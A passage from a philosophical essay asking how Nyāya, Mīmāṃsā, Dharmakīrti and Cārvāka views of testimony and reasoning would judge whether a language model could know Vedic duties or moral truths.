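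Nyāya holds that the words must come from a trustworthy speaker, who in the Veda's case is God. A reasoning machine might do better under this view than under Mīmāṃsā, because it could follow Udayana's proof of God as well as a person could, though it would have the same difficulty connecting this God with the Veda. The machine would not be a trustworthy speaker about heaven, because it has not perceived heaven, so its users would be relying on whoever had.

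Dharmakīrti would ask what the people who composed the words meant and whether they were right. A language model may be very good at answering the first question, because it is trained on an enormous number of texts that show how people use words. But understanding what the words mean does not establish whether the agnihotra leads to heaven. The model could apply his three tests to the scriptures in its training data, but he did not think passing them gives certainty.

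On his theory, words inform people only by revealing what a speaker wishes to say. If the model has no wishes, its users can learn from its words only by tracing them to the people who wrote its training text. A Mīmāṃsaka, who does not tie meaning to a speaker's intention, could more easily accept that the model's sentences mean something, but he would still need a reason to think them true.

### The same limit for human beings

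Kumārila's arguments were about human beings, and they don't make the problem any worse for a machine. A boy who watches his father's agnihotra without knowing the Veda lacks the same premise as the machine with its records, and a genius who didn't know the Veda would lack it too. On Mīmāṃsā's view, a learned Brahmin knows more about dharma than either of them because a teacher taught him the Veda, not because he reasons better.

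A reader who rejects the Veda's authority will judge the machines differently. A Cārvāka would say that the machine with only observations has missed nothing, because sacrifices have no results after death. He would say that the machine that derives duties from the Veda reasons correctly from false premises.

Dharmakīrti might rate the observing machine's abilities higher than Kumārila would. He thought reasoning can establish the Four Noble Truths, so a machine with enough evidence about craving and suffering could perhaps infer what he considered the most important part of the Buddha's teaching.

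If people can recognize by reason that pointless cruelty is wrong, a machine with the same kind of reason could too, even if it knew nothing about the agnihotra. Whether any machine has that kind of reason depends on what moral understanding requires. Kumārila's arguments do not help answer that question, because he denied that even human beings can gain moral knowledge through reason.
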